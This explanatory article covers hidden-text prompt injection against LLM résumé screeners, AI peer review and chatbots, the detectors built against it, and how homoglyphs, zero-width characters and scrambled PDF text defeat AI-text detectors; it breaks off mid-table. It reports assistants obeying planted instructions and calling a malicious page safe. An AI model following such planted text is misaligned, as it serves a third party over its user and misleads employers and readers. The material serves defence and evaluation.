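# Invisible Ink and Other Ways of Gaming AI Detectors and Evaluators, and Their Limits

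## How a person and a machine can read the same thing differently

An AI evaluator is an automated system that scores, ranks, labels or reviews what people submit to it. Employers use such systems to sort résumés, search engines use them to order web pages, and schools use them to look for essays that a chatbot wrote. People with a stake in the result sometimes alter their submission so that the system misreads it while a human reader notices nothing. The best-known method is to put white text on a white page, as a kind of invisible ink.

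A recruiter who opens a one-page PDF résumé might see a name, two jobs, a degree and a short list of skills, with an empty margin below. The screening model also receives forty more skills that the applicant typed into the margin in white. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows real cases from the files of hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. In one, skill names in the background color follow the ordinary text. In another, a sentence meant for the screening system sits at the foot of the page in type about one point high.

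A person and a machine can read the same PDF differently because the file stores text as drawing commands that specify each character's font, size, color and position. Software that displays the page follows these commands, so white letters on a white background are invisible. Text extraction, which produces the text a model receives, keeps the characters but usually discards their color and size. It can also pick up text beyond the edge of the page or behind a picture. Some systems instead use optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page. They get roughly what the recruiter sees, so they miss the skills written in white.

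Next, software splits the characters into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, which are often parts of words. A person recognizes a letter by its shape, but a computer recognizes it by its code. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" are homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, so swapping one for the other changes the tokens a word is split into. Zero-width characters, which take up no visible space on the screen, can also change how a word is split.

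Older systems then score the page by counting words. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works through the basic rule, which multiplies a word's frequency in the document by its rarity in the whole collection. If "apple" accounts for 6 of a page's 30 words, its frequency is 6/30 = 0.2. If 4 of the 40 documents in the collection contain the word, its rarity is 40/4 = 10, and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 on a search for "apple". Adding ten copies of the word in white text on a white background would raise the frequency to 16/40 = 0.4 and double the score to 4, without any change that visitors could see.

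A screening system built on a language model joins the employer's instructions and the résumé into one sequence of tokens, and the model produces a rating from the whole sequence rather than by counting skills. The sequence does not record that forty of the skills were written in white text.

### Thresholds and errors

Many evaluators are classifiers, which assign labels such as "spam" or "invite to interview". A classifier usually computes a number and then compares it with a threshold, a cutoff the operator chooses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another.

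In this invented example, an employer uses a classifier to flag 100 résumés containing manipulated text among 10,000 honest ones.

| Threshold | Manipulated résumés flagged | Honest résumés flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 200 of 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 90/290 = 31% |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 10 of 10,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 60/70 = 86% |

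Recall is the share of manipulated items that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulated. People often confuse the last two, but the lenient row shows how different they can be. More than two thirds of the flagged applicants did nothing wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because there are so many honest applicants.

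Precision therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If a fraction p of the pile is manipulated, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

At the lenient threshold, the same classifier's precision rises from 31% to 83% when one résumé in ten is manipulated. The 31% figure is the realistic one for résumés, since Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of them.

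An operator should choose between the rows based on what happens after a file is flagged. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page wanted very high precision even at the expense of recall, because users look only at the first few tens of results. A recruiter who rejects flagged applicants unread has a more serious reason to need high precision, since a false flag rejects someone who did nothing wrong. A recruiter who checks the flagged files can accept the lenient row.

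All of these rates describe only the files they were measured on. Assuming they apply to new files is safer when the people submitting those files are indifferent to the classifier than when they are trying to get past it. Once applicants learn what a check responds to, they can change what they submit, so last year's recall may be a poor guide to this year's.

### Two aims and three routes

Some people want to avoid being flagged. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay wants it to pass as human work when checked by an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A sender of junk mail wants to get it past the spam filter. Other people want a favorable judgment, such as an interview, a good review of a paper, or a place at the top of the search results. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define web spamming as deliberate action meant to trigger "unjustifiably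 favorable relevance or importance" for a page, given its true value.

Operators are more likely to notice an applicant who tricks a screening system into a high ranking than a student who evades an AI detector. The student's work never reaches the flagged pile, so the operator sees only that the pile is small. The applicant's résumé is at the top of the shortlist, where somebody will probably read it eventually, though an honest candidate may have lost the place by then.

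Gaming does not always involve concealment. *Spam*, a section of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, compares gaming search engines to the way some firms put a long string of A's at the front of their names to come early in the yellow pages. Anyone can see the A's and draw conclusions. Gaming is harder for an operator to deal with when a human reader cannot see it, which people achieve in three ways.

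The skills typed in white text on the résumé add content that only the machine reads. Swapping a Latin letter for its Cyrillic lookalike changes how visible text is encoded without adding words. Pictures and sound reach a model as long lists of numbers, and a person can change those numbers by small amounts computed to alter the output. This is called an adversarial perturbation.

These routes require different skills and leave different evidence. Typing white text takes only a word processor and no knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that employers screen automatically but has never seen the system, its prompts or how it parses files. Making a perturbation takes computation and usually some access to the target model or a similar one. An employer can find skills typed in white by comparing the displayed page with the extracted text, but a photograph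 with slightly altered pixels contains no second text to compare.

### Prompt injection

Added text can do more when the evaluator is a language model. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to serve the submitter's aim instead of the operator's task. Data injection adds concealed content, such as the forty skills, without giving an order, while instruction injection tells the model what to do or conclude. Data injection applies the old keyword trick to language models, and it makes up more than 90% of the résumé cases that Zhang and colleagues found. Instruction injection is a newer kind of trick, since a program that counts words can't follow instructions.

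Willison (2023) gives a very simple demonstration in *Prompt injection*, a post on his software blog. He instructed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate whatever followed into French. The text that followed asked for pirate English instead, and GPT-3 produced pirate English. The application had only joined the developer's text and the user's text, and the model continued the result.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment: an employer asks a model to score a CV, and hidden text in the CV instructs the model to approve the candidate. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never treat the data as a command. David C argues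 that language models can't separate the two this way, because they only process a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or mark off the material to be judged. Both measures lower the risk, but David C doubts that anyone will remove it as completely as with databases.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to the first step inside the model, which looks up each token in a table and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. The entry for "approve" is the same whether the employer wrote the word or the applicant put it in a margin. The model must therefore infer from context which words to act on and which to assess, but the applicant can write context too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker by how the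 text sounds rather than by its label.

Zverev and colleagues also tested their diagnosis. They rotated the vectors of all data tokens, so that the same word had a different vector in each role, and then trained several small open models to work with the change. Averaged across models, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The drop supports the idea that the missing marker is part of the problem. The remaining 28.1% suggests that there are other causes, or that a marker added at the input does not determine what happens in later layers. None of these models had dedicated safety training, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to commercial products. Still, planted instructions failed more often than they worked in these tests, even against undefended models.

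### From search engines to chatbots

Hidden keywords are nearly as old as web search. *Spam* recounts that early engines ranked pages by how often the search terms appeared, so a seller of golf property on Maui had reason to repeat "maui golf real estate" many times. The repetitions annoyed visitors, and spammers began to print them in the background color, which hid the words from visitors but not from the engine's indexing software. By 1998 Brin and Page had complained that people abused any text on a page that users did not see directly. Some spammers also used cloaking, in which a web server sends one page to the search engine and another to the visitor. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that spam of all kinds made up 10 to 15% of the web's content in 2005. The engines adapted, for instance by giving little or no weight to the keyword lists in a page's header. Google's spam policies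 forbid white-on-white text, off-screen text and type of size zero when they are used to manipulate rankings, but allow tabs and menus that fold text away for the reader's convenience. *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page*, published by Search Engine Roundtable in January 2023, reported Google's position that hidden text would not lift one site above another.

Job applicants used hidden text long before language models. An undated article by ERE, a publication for recruiters, describes a human resources director who thought her software was broken because the same five applicants topped the results whatever keywords she entered. When she pasted a résumé into a word processor and turned all the type black, the keywords appeared between the paragraphs. By 2009, according to Firsthand's *Why Sneaky Resume Tactics May No Longer Aid Job Hunters* (2009), some newer recruiting software gave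 little credit to a skill that was not tied to a job, and another product highlighted every keyword, including white ones. Chatbots that read web pages then gave hidden text a new use. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in material that a model will retrieve, and showed that text invisible to the user could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. Willison reports that the researcher Mark Riedl put a white note to Bing on his academic profile, after which Bing described him as an expert on time travel. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, credits a similar demonstration in March 2023 by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with bringing the problem to wide attention. The machine-extracted text of Narayanan's biography at Princeton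 University ends with a request for chatbots to include the word "cow". Less playful uses followed, including hidden requests for a good review in 18 preprints in 2025. By August 2026, white-on-white text had also appeared in a US court filing, according to Walsh's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026).

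## Checking a document for text that only the machine reads

An operator can find most hidden text by comparing what appears on the page with what the model receives. For a single résumé, the operator can copy everything in the file into a plain text editor and read the result beside the page, which takes a minute. Checking thousands of files requires software that can handle the many ways of hiding text in a file.

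In The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs*, a Mac software developer uses an ordinary PDF editor to add the same instruction three times to one page of a help manual, once in white, once behind a picture and once in one-point type. The only visible trace is a faint line where the one-point text sits. All three copies appear in full in the pane that lists the file's stored text.

### Where hidden text can sit

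Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, built a program that looks for hidden prompts. His paper *PhantomLint* (2025) lists nine ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages. The table groups these methods into families and adds hiding text in metadata, which *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) also covers.

| Family | How it works | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Color | The letters match the background or are fully transparent | Measure the contrast between text and background, or look for text areas with almost no visible ink |
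| Size | The type is too small to read | List all text below a minimum size |
| Position | The text lies beyond the page edge, behind a picture or in a clipping area of zero size | Compare the text's coordinates with the page edge, and the stored text with an OCR reading of the page |
| Layers and display settings | The file contains the text but tells software not to draw it | Switch on every layer, extract the text and compare it with the normal page |
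| Metadata and comments | The text sits in document properties, in comments in a web page's code or in image descriptions | List every field that the system passes to the model |
| Fonts | The font draws different letters from the stored ones | Compare the stored text with an OCR reading of the page |

A rule that measures one property, such as type size, is fast but finds only one kind of concealment. Comparing the stored text with an OCR reading of the page works for every kind except metadata, which doesn't appear on the page even in a legitimate file. The comparison also avoids some false alarms, such as those caused by searchable scans. These store invisible text over the page image, so a rule against invisible text would flag them all. A comparison would pass them because the stored text matches the image.

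A font file contains a table that links each character code to a glyph, the shape shown on screen. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, altered these links so that the code for one letter displays the shape of another. A reader then sees different text from what text extraction returns. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes test papers in which a stored instruction appears on the page as something harmless, such as a copyright notice. Rules on color, size and position may miss this because the notice can look like ordinary print. OCR would still return the words of the notice, which don't match the stored instruction.

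A document can also show people text that the machine doesn't read. LayerX, a browser-security company, made a web page that shows the user dangerous instructions while an AI assistant reads video game fan fiction. The assistant then tells the user that the page is safe. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) lists eleven assistants that the page fooled, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. A thorough comparison therefore covers both displayed words missing from the stored text and stored words missing from the page.

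A check can also miss text because of the extraction program it uses. Murray found that pdftotext, a common one, skips text on a switched-off layer and text outside the page's outer boundary. ChatGPT could still read both when he tried it in August 2025. An operator who checks résumés with pdftotext could therefore pass one as clean when it contains hidden text that the model will receive. Murray's program switches on all layers and enlarges the page before extracting text.

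### What reaches the model

Hidden text can affect a verdict only if the evaluator's text extraction picks it up. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested this step separately. He placed a sentence above the title of a conference paper in ordinary black, in white and in tiny type, then gave the PDFs to several tools. He examined the extracted text or, for the chat services, asked a question that would show whether the service had received the sentence.

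ChatGPT picked up all three versions, and so did PyMuPDF, a free extraction library. Google's Gemini web service picked up only the black one, so Keuper inferred that it worked from pictures of the pages. Mistral OCR, a commercial document reader, returned the white and tiny text when Keuper supplied the PDF but not when he supplied an image. An operator whose vendor says its product "uses OCR" therefore still needs to know whether the OCR step receives a picture or the original file.

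Keuper's result for Gemini may already be out of date. Google's *Document understanding*, a guide for developers, states that the system extracts the text embedded in a PDF and gives it to Gemini 3 models. The guide covers Google's programming interface, while Keuper tested the web service, so the two don't conflict. But an employer who chose Gemini in 2025 because it ignored white text should test it again.

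According to *File inputs*, OpenAI's newer models also receive both the extracted text and an image of each page of a PDF, and Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Claude. The hidden words still reach the model, but it can check them against the image. For Word files, OpenAI passes on only the extracted text, so the model has no image to compare it with. Converting the files to PDF first, as Murray suggests for his own program, solves this problem.

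Web pages go through a similar step. In September, Saxton (2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*) put up an imitation council page about bin collections and asked the AI agents on his home system about the bins. The page contained six instructions for AI systems, five of them hidden from visitors. The visible one reached the model, and so did three of the hidden ones: a block that the page's code marked as not for display, white text and a one-pixel element. The other two, a comment in the code and an image description, did not, because the extractor kept only the page's text.

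The model followed none of the page's four instructions. Saxton put his question to it in three ways, including through an agent that could send email and write files, and each time the model answered the question and listed the instructions as untrusted text. He doesn't rely on that result, since the next page will use different wording. His safeguard is a separate program that blocks an agent from writing, sending or running anything once the agent has read a web page. That works for an agent that could do damage by acting, but it doesn't help an employer whose system only scores résumés, because the score is what the applicant wants to change.

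Each of these tests covers only one system at one time, and such behavior can change with any product version. An operator can repeat Keuper's test by hiding a harmless, unusual phrase in a sample file, once for each family in the table, and asking the system whether the phrase is there. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after every update.

### Comparing the page with the stored text

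Murray's PhantomLint automates the comparison. It first checks whether each block of text in a document resembles any of ten stock phrases typical of hidden prompts. If a block does, the program makes an image of the small area where it should appear, runs OCR on the image and lists the stored words that OCR didn't find. It raises an alarm when the missing words overlap with the suspicious wording.

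Keeping the area small helps the program catch hidden text that also appears in full view elsewhere on the page, such as an example in a paper about prompt injection. If the program compared whole pages, it would match the hidden copy to the visible one and miss it. OCR can also read some text that is too faint for people to see, so a plain comparison would treat that text as visible. Murray reduces this problem by blurring low-contrast areas before running OCR.

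PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 26 files that Murray made for testing, which covered every method in his catalogue. It also found all 113 hidden prompts in a collection of real CVs, papers, theses and web pages, and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. On the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Two came from OCR errors near non-English letters and one from a passage in deliberately small type.

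The perfect score on real documents is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of them by searching Google for typical prompt phrases, and the program's own list contains similar phrases. Both his search and the program would have had trouble finding a prompt with unusual wording. Murray chose the ICML papers because the organizers had reported hidden prompts in accepted submissions, but PhantomLint found none. The writers may have removed the prompts before publication, or the program may have missed them.

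PhantomLint is slow, taking 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. That is acceptable for a journal that handles a few submissions a day. For an employer, the first step is a bigger problem than the speed, because a hidden list of skills doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases and so never reaches the comparison.

### Two detectors for résumés

Zhang and colleagues designed their detectors with such lists in mind. Both first check for hidden text and then assess the intent behind it. hireEZ now uses both in its products.

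The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts with four rules, which it applies to each piece of text in the PDF:

- The type is smaller than 4 points.
- The text color is too close to the background. The program treats each color as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and computes the straight-line distance between the two colors. Black on white gives about 442, and the rule flags anything below 15.
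- The area looks almost uniform. The program makes an image of the area where the text should be and flags it if the standard deviation of the pixel brightness is below 3.0.
- The area contains almost no ink, meaning that less than 1.5% of its pixels differ from the background.

About 2% of résumés trigger at least one rule. GPT-5 receives only the flagged excerpts from these résumés and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. A recruiter gets the excerpt with the verdict and can check the verdict directly.

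The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives GPT-5 images of all the pages and all the extracted text, then prompts it to identify any text missing from the images and judge whether the hiding looks intentional. Because the analyzer has no rules for specific hiding methods, it can expose methods that nobody has written a rule for.

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and then checked samples by hand.

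| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Truly manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the page comparison flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The precision figures follow from this table. If the samples are typical, 517 + 0.6 × 276 = 682.6 of the rule-based detector's 793 flags were correct, or 86.1%. For the page comparison, 517 + 41 = 558 of 602 flags were correct, or 92.7%. Together they found about 724 manipulated résumés, of which the rules caught 94% and the page comparison 77%.

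The rules and the page comparison raise false alarms for different reasons. The rules tend to flag decorative text in the background color, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers. These usually come from the applicant's template. In the page comparison, the vision model sometimes flags plainly visible text as hidden, especially in long documents. A recruiter can dismiss these errors by looking at the page.

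The rule-based detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per résumé, while the page comparison takes 24.82 seconds and costs $0.0134. For 10,000 résumés, the rules would take just under 4 hours and cost about $1, and the page comparison would take about 69 hours and cost $134. An employer could run the rules on every résumé and the page comparison only on those the rules flag. In this data, nearly every résumé flagged by both would have been manipulated, and the page comparison would have added about $11 to the cost. But this approach would have missed about 29% of the manipulated résumés that at least one of the detectors found.

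The number of résumés that both detectors missed is much less certain. A check of 100 unflagged files found no hidden text, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Three percent of 61,151 is about 1,800, more than twice the number the detectors found, so Zhang and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds. They also left out about a quarter of the 83,277 résumés because one of the detectors, usually the page comparison, failed to process them. Most of these files were unusually long, so the published figures may not hold for long résumés.

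### Why checking the text alone fails

Several companies and research groups offer detectors that look for prompt injection in plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. The counts below are calculated from their reported recall and precision.

| Detector | Manipulated résumés flagged (of 100) | Honest résumés flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
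|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87% but a precision of only 0.9%. Its 87 correct flags were among about 9,700 in total (87 / 0.009), so about 9,600 flags fell on honest applicants. It flagged honest résumés at a higher rate (about 97%) than manipulated ones, so a flag was no evidence of manipulation. The rarity of manipulation wasn't the main reason for the low precision, because flagging all 10,000 files would have given a precision of 1%, slightly better than DataSentinel's.

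PromptArmor and PromptGuard had the opposite problem. They rarely flagged anyone, honest or not, because they were designed to recognize instructions to a model. Most hidden text in résumés consists of skills and job requirements, which look like normal résumé content once the color and size are removed. A detector that receives only the words can't be tuned to catch hidden text that would be unremarkable if it were visible.

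The comparison somewhat favors Zhang and colleagues' new detectors, because the 100 manipulated résumés came from those that both detectors had flagged. This excludes any case that only a text-based detector would catch. The test shows that the three products are poor at finding concealed résumé text, but it can't measure how much better the new detectors are.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a separate benchmark, tests text-based detection on instructions, where it ought to do better. It consists of 29,322 generated one-page PDFs, a third of which contain hidden instructions. PromptGuard caught only 25.2% of the injected files from the extracted text, though that is five times its recall on résumés.

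Their own detector combines the extracted text with the PDF's structure, such as coordinates, type sizes and display settings. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 injected ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. The better of two models that used structure alone scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.96 for the combined detector.

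Even so, a 4% false positive rate is high for ordinary use. If 1% of files were manipulated, precision would be 0.998 × 0.01 / (0.998 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99), or about 20%, so four flags in five would be wrong. The real figure could be better or worse, because nearly all the false alarms came from harmless files that Thienpreecha and Subramanian had made to resemble the injected ones, and nobody knows how common such files are among real submissions.

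In their tests, a simple model that used only word statistics classified every file correctly because it had learned to spot leftover markers and stock phrases from the program that generated the attacks. Real files would not contain these, so a high test score can be misleading. An operator comparing products should therefore ask where the test documents came from.

### Cleaning the file and marking it as data

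Instead of trying to catch each manipulated file, an operator can limit what hidden text is able to do. Barach's ResumeShield, an open-source program, prepares every résumé in four steps before a model scores it:

1. It keeps only the text that a browser would display, and drops hidden elements, comments and metadata.
2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones.
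3. It searches for phrases that give orders to an evaluator and replaces them with a visible note of the removal.
4. It places the remaining text between markers, and the employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything between them as material to assess and never as commands. The program first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't close the marked section early.

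A separate part of the program scores how suspicious each file is and can send it to a person for review. The cleaning doesn't depend on that score, so a file the detector misses still goes through all four steps.

Barach tested the program on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained instructions. He counted an attack as successful if the model followed the instruction, if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the same résumé without the instruction, or if the résumé moved up to the top verdict. All 72 attacks succeeded with no defense, 16.7% succeeded with the first three steps, and none succeeded with the fourth step alone. Barach concludes that marking the résumé as data is more effective than filtering.

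His experiment can't support that conclusion, because it didn't test a language model. The "screener" was a short program that Barach wrote to obey commands outside the markers and ignore commands inside them, so the fourth step was bound to score zero. He acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly, but maintains that the ranking of the two methods would hold. That ranking depends on the same assumption as the zero score. Some planted instructions still worked even on the models that Zverev and colleagues had rebuilt to separate data from instructions, and markers made of ordinary text are a weaker signal than a change to the model itself.

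The 16.7% also depends on how Barach built the test. He used nine techniques with eight résumés each, half with well-known phrases and half with paraphrases written to avoid his phrase list. The first step removes six of the techniques completely. That leaves 24 résumés, and the third step catches the 12 with well-known phrases. The other 12 are 16.7% of the original 72. A larger share of paraphrases would have raised the figure.

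The experiment does show what kind of attack gets past filtering. The first step keeps only displayed text, so all 12 attacks that survived were instructions a reader could have seen on the page. Cleaning helps an employer a lot even if some attacks still work, because the recruiter and the model now receive the same text.

The current version of ResumeShield can't do this for most real applications because it doesn't handle PDF or Word files. For PDFs, an operator can do something similar by converting each page to an image and giving the model only the images. Keuper's test suggests that this removes white and tiny text, but it may also introduce reading errors, and it won't reliably remove text that is faint but still visible.

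### The concealment dilemma

ResumeShield's detector flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés and none of the 32 clean ones. All four it missed contained a paraphrased instruction in plain view. Barach calls this pattern a "concealment dilemma". Rewording the instruction can get it past a search for known phrases, but hiding it leaves evidence whatever the wording. To avoid both checks, the applicant must leave the instruction visible, where any recruiter who opens the file will see it.

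The four misses are weak evidence for this. Barach's detector had a rule for each of the eight hiding techniques in the test, so it's no surprise that it found all 64 files that used them. Only eight files had visible instructions, and the detector missed four of them. An applicant who used a hiding technique that the detector had no rule for would not have faced the same choice.

Murray's OCR comparison found text hidden by every method he tried, including a font, without needing a rule for each. This supports Barach's argument, though Murray's font turned every letter into a blank, and he did not test one that displays a different, innocent sentence.

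Acrostics, in which the first letters of words spell out a message, are harder to fit into the argument. Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained their detector without acrostics, then tested it on pairs of files, one with an acrostic and one harmless. It gave the manipulated file the higher score in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. An acrostic can sit in ordinary visible text, where a reader sees every letter and still misses the message. The benchmark did not test whether a model would detect the message and follow it.

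The dilemma also depends on someone opening the file. If a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, that recruiter will see a visible instruction that works, as Barach's argument requires. If software sends the interview invitations, nobody may look at the file until much later. Some people take the risk or don't think about it. Murray's collection of real documents included two CVs with prompts in plain view.

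So the dilemma is a good reason to check for hidden text instead of particular wording, provided that the checks compare the whole page with the stored text and that people read the files that score well. The dilemma gives less protection against skills listed in hidden text, because an applicant loses little by making those visible.

### Hidden content that gives no order

At best, marking a résumé as data stops a model from obeying instructions hidden in it. It doesn't stop the model from counting forty extra hidden skills, because the employer has asked it to assess skills and the markers label these as material to assess. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would give credit for all of them.

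Removing undisplayed text does work here, as Barach points out, because it doesn't depend on what the words say. His test contained only instructions, so he has no figures for hidden data. But since most hidden injections in résumés are data, an employer with time for only one measure should start with the first of Barach's four steps rather than the last, which he recommends.

After the hidden text is removed, an applicant can still list the same skills in visible text. Neither cleaning nor marking helps then, and the employer faces the old problem of checking whether a candidate's claims are true. The employer can give less weight to a skill that no job on the résumé supports, as some recruiting software already did in 2009, or ask for a copy of the certificate. Because the claim is now visible, a recruiter can also ask about it in an interview.

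## Checking text for altered characters

Someone comparing a page with its extracted text by eye will notice forty extra skills, but not a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". Software can find the swap from the character codes. Students and spammers can both use such changes. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested message delivery and found that lookalike and invisible characters survived transmission by SMS and by RCS, a newer messaging standard, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

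### How AI-text detectors work

Most detectors use one of two methods. Probability-based detectors run the text through a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a text made up of likely tokens suggests a machine. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. In 200 samples, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured an average of 30 for machine text and 40 for human text. The standard deviations were about 12 and 19, so the two groups overlapped heavily and a threshold on perplexity alone would misjudge many texts.

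Newer detectors refine the use of perplexity. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how much two models' predictions differ. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with the alternatives to which the model assigned a high probability at that point.

The other method is to train a classifier on many texts labeled as human or machine-written. Developers often start from RoBERTa or DeBERTa, language models built to analyze text rather than write it. The classifier may learn patterns that have little to do with authorship. Creanga and Dinu's RoBERTa detector seemed to respond to formal writing with a varied vocabulary. At its default threshold, it labeled 76.3% of human research abstracts as machine-written. A threshold strict enough to avoid mislabeling any of the abstracts reduced its detection rate for machine text to 1.2%.

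### One word, different tokens

Many language models store a common word such as "language" as a single token. If someone replaces the first "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike, the word looks the same to a reader but no longer matches that token, so the software splits it into pieces, perhaps "l", "а", "ngu" and "age". Adding a zero-width character in the middle doesn't change how the word looks either, but might split it into "lang", the invisible character and "uage". The exact pieces vary between models.

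Suppose a model gives the normal word a probability of 0.2, so its perplexity is 1/0.2 = 5. The altered word's four pieces might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Their product is one in ten million, so the perplexity is the fourth root of ten million, or about 56. By this measure, the altered word looks much less like something a chatbot would write.

One swapped letter can disrupt a whole word, so a few swaps can have a large effect. In an example from *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024), changing 10% of the characters altered the tokenization 70% of the time.

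Trained classifiers don't calculate perplexity, but altered characters disrupt their input too. Creanga and Dinu suggest that character swaps turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three widely used models split altered words into pieces instead of marking them as unknown. In both accounts, the classifier has to classify sequences unlike those in its training data.

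### How far detection falls

Researchers have known about the weakness since before ChatGPT existed. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* tested lookalike letters in 2020. Creo and Pudasaini later tried them on seven detectors, using a score that is 1 when all of a detector's labels are correct and 0 when its labels are unrelated to the truth. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when they swapped 5% of the characters, and to −0.01 when they swapped every character they could.

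Swapping letters made most of these detectors label everything as human. DetectGPT and Ghostbuster did so at first, but with more swaps they labeled almost everything as machine-written. A student who swaps letters without knowing which detector the school uses could therefore make an accusation more likely.

In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu measured the effect on their RoBERTa detector at several levels of substitution.

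| Characters swapped | Machine texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 15% | 60% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 59% |

Detection stopped falling once the alteration rate reached about 20%, or roughly 60 letters per text. Creanga and Dinu don't explain why. The remaining 59% detection rate offers limited reassurance, because the detector also flags most formal human writing at this threshold.

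In *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification*, Creo (2025) misled a detector without changing any characters. A PDF gives the position of each character, so the file can list the characters in any order and the page will still look normal to a reader. Creo's program, PDFuzz, scrambles that order, so text extraction that follows it returns gibberish.

He tested it on 1,000 essays with ArguGPT, a trained classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 50.4%, about what it would score by labeling every essay human-written. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human essays, the share of machine-written essays it caught fell from 73.4% to 0.2%.

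Cleaning the characters can't help here, because each one is ordinary. But the trick is easy to notice, because a teacher who copies a paragraph into a text editor will see gibberish. OCR reads the words in their displayed order. Creo tested only one detector, and he assumed that it received text in the file's order. Software that sorts characters by their position on the page would probably recover the essay.

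### Cleaning the text before scoring it

Lookalike and zero-width characters are easier to undo. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, October 2026) measured how well cleaning works for nine detectors.

They first scored 720 unaltered human texts with each detector and set its threshold at the score that only 1% exceeded. They then checked the threshold on another 720 unaltered human texts. For Binoculars, 6 of these (0.8%) exceeded the threshold, as did 531 of 720 machine texts. Binoculars therefore detects 74% of machine text at a false positive rate of about 1%.

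The basic cleaning has three steps, in this order:

1. Delete zero-width characters.
2. Replace lookalike letters with the Latin letters they resemble, using a table of 47 pairs.
3. Apply NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that turns variant forms of a character, such as extra-wide letters, into the plain form.

Shill and Nandi also tested a version that reduces each run of spaces to a single space. Each step repairs only its own kind of change. NFKC does not change a Cyrillic "а" because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. Creanga and Dinu confirmed this on their detector, which missed 41% of altered texts with or without NFKC, but only 2% after they applied a lookalike table. A detector whose vendor promises "Unicode normalization" may therefore have no protection against lookalikes.

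The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector caught at the 1% threshold. The "cleaned" columns are calculated from the percentages that Shill and Nandi report.

| Detector | Unaltered | Zero-width | Lookalikes | Lookalikes, cleaned | Extra spaces | Extra spaces, cleaned |
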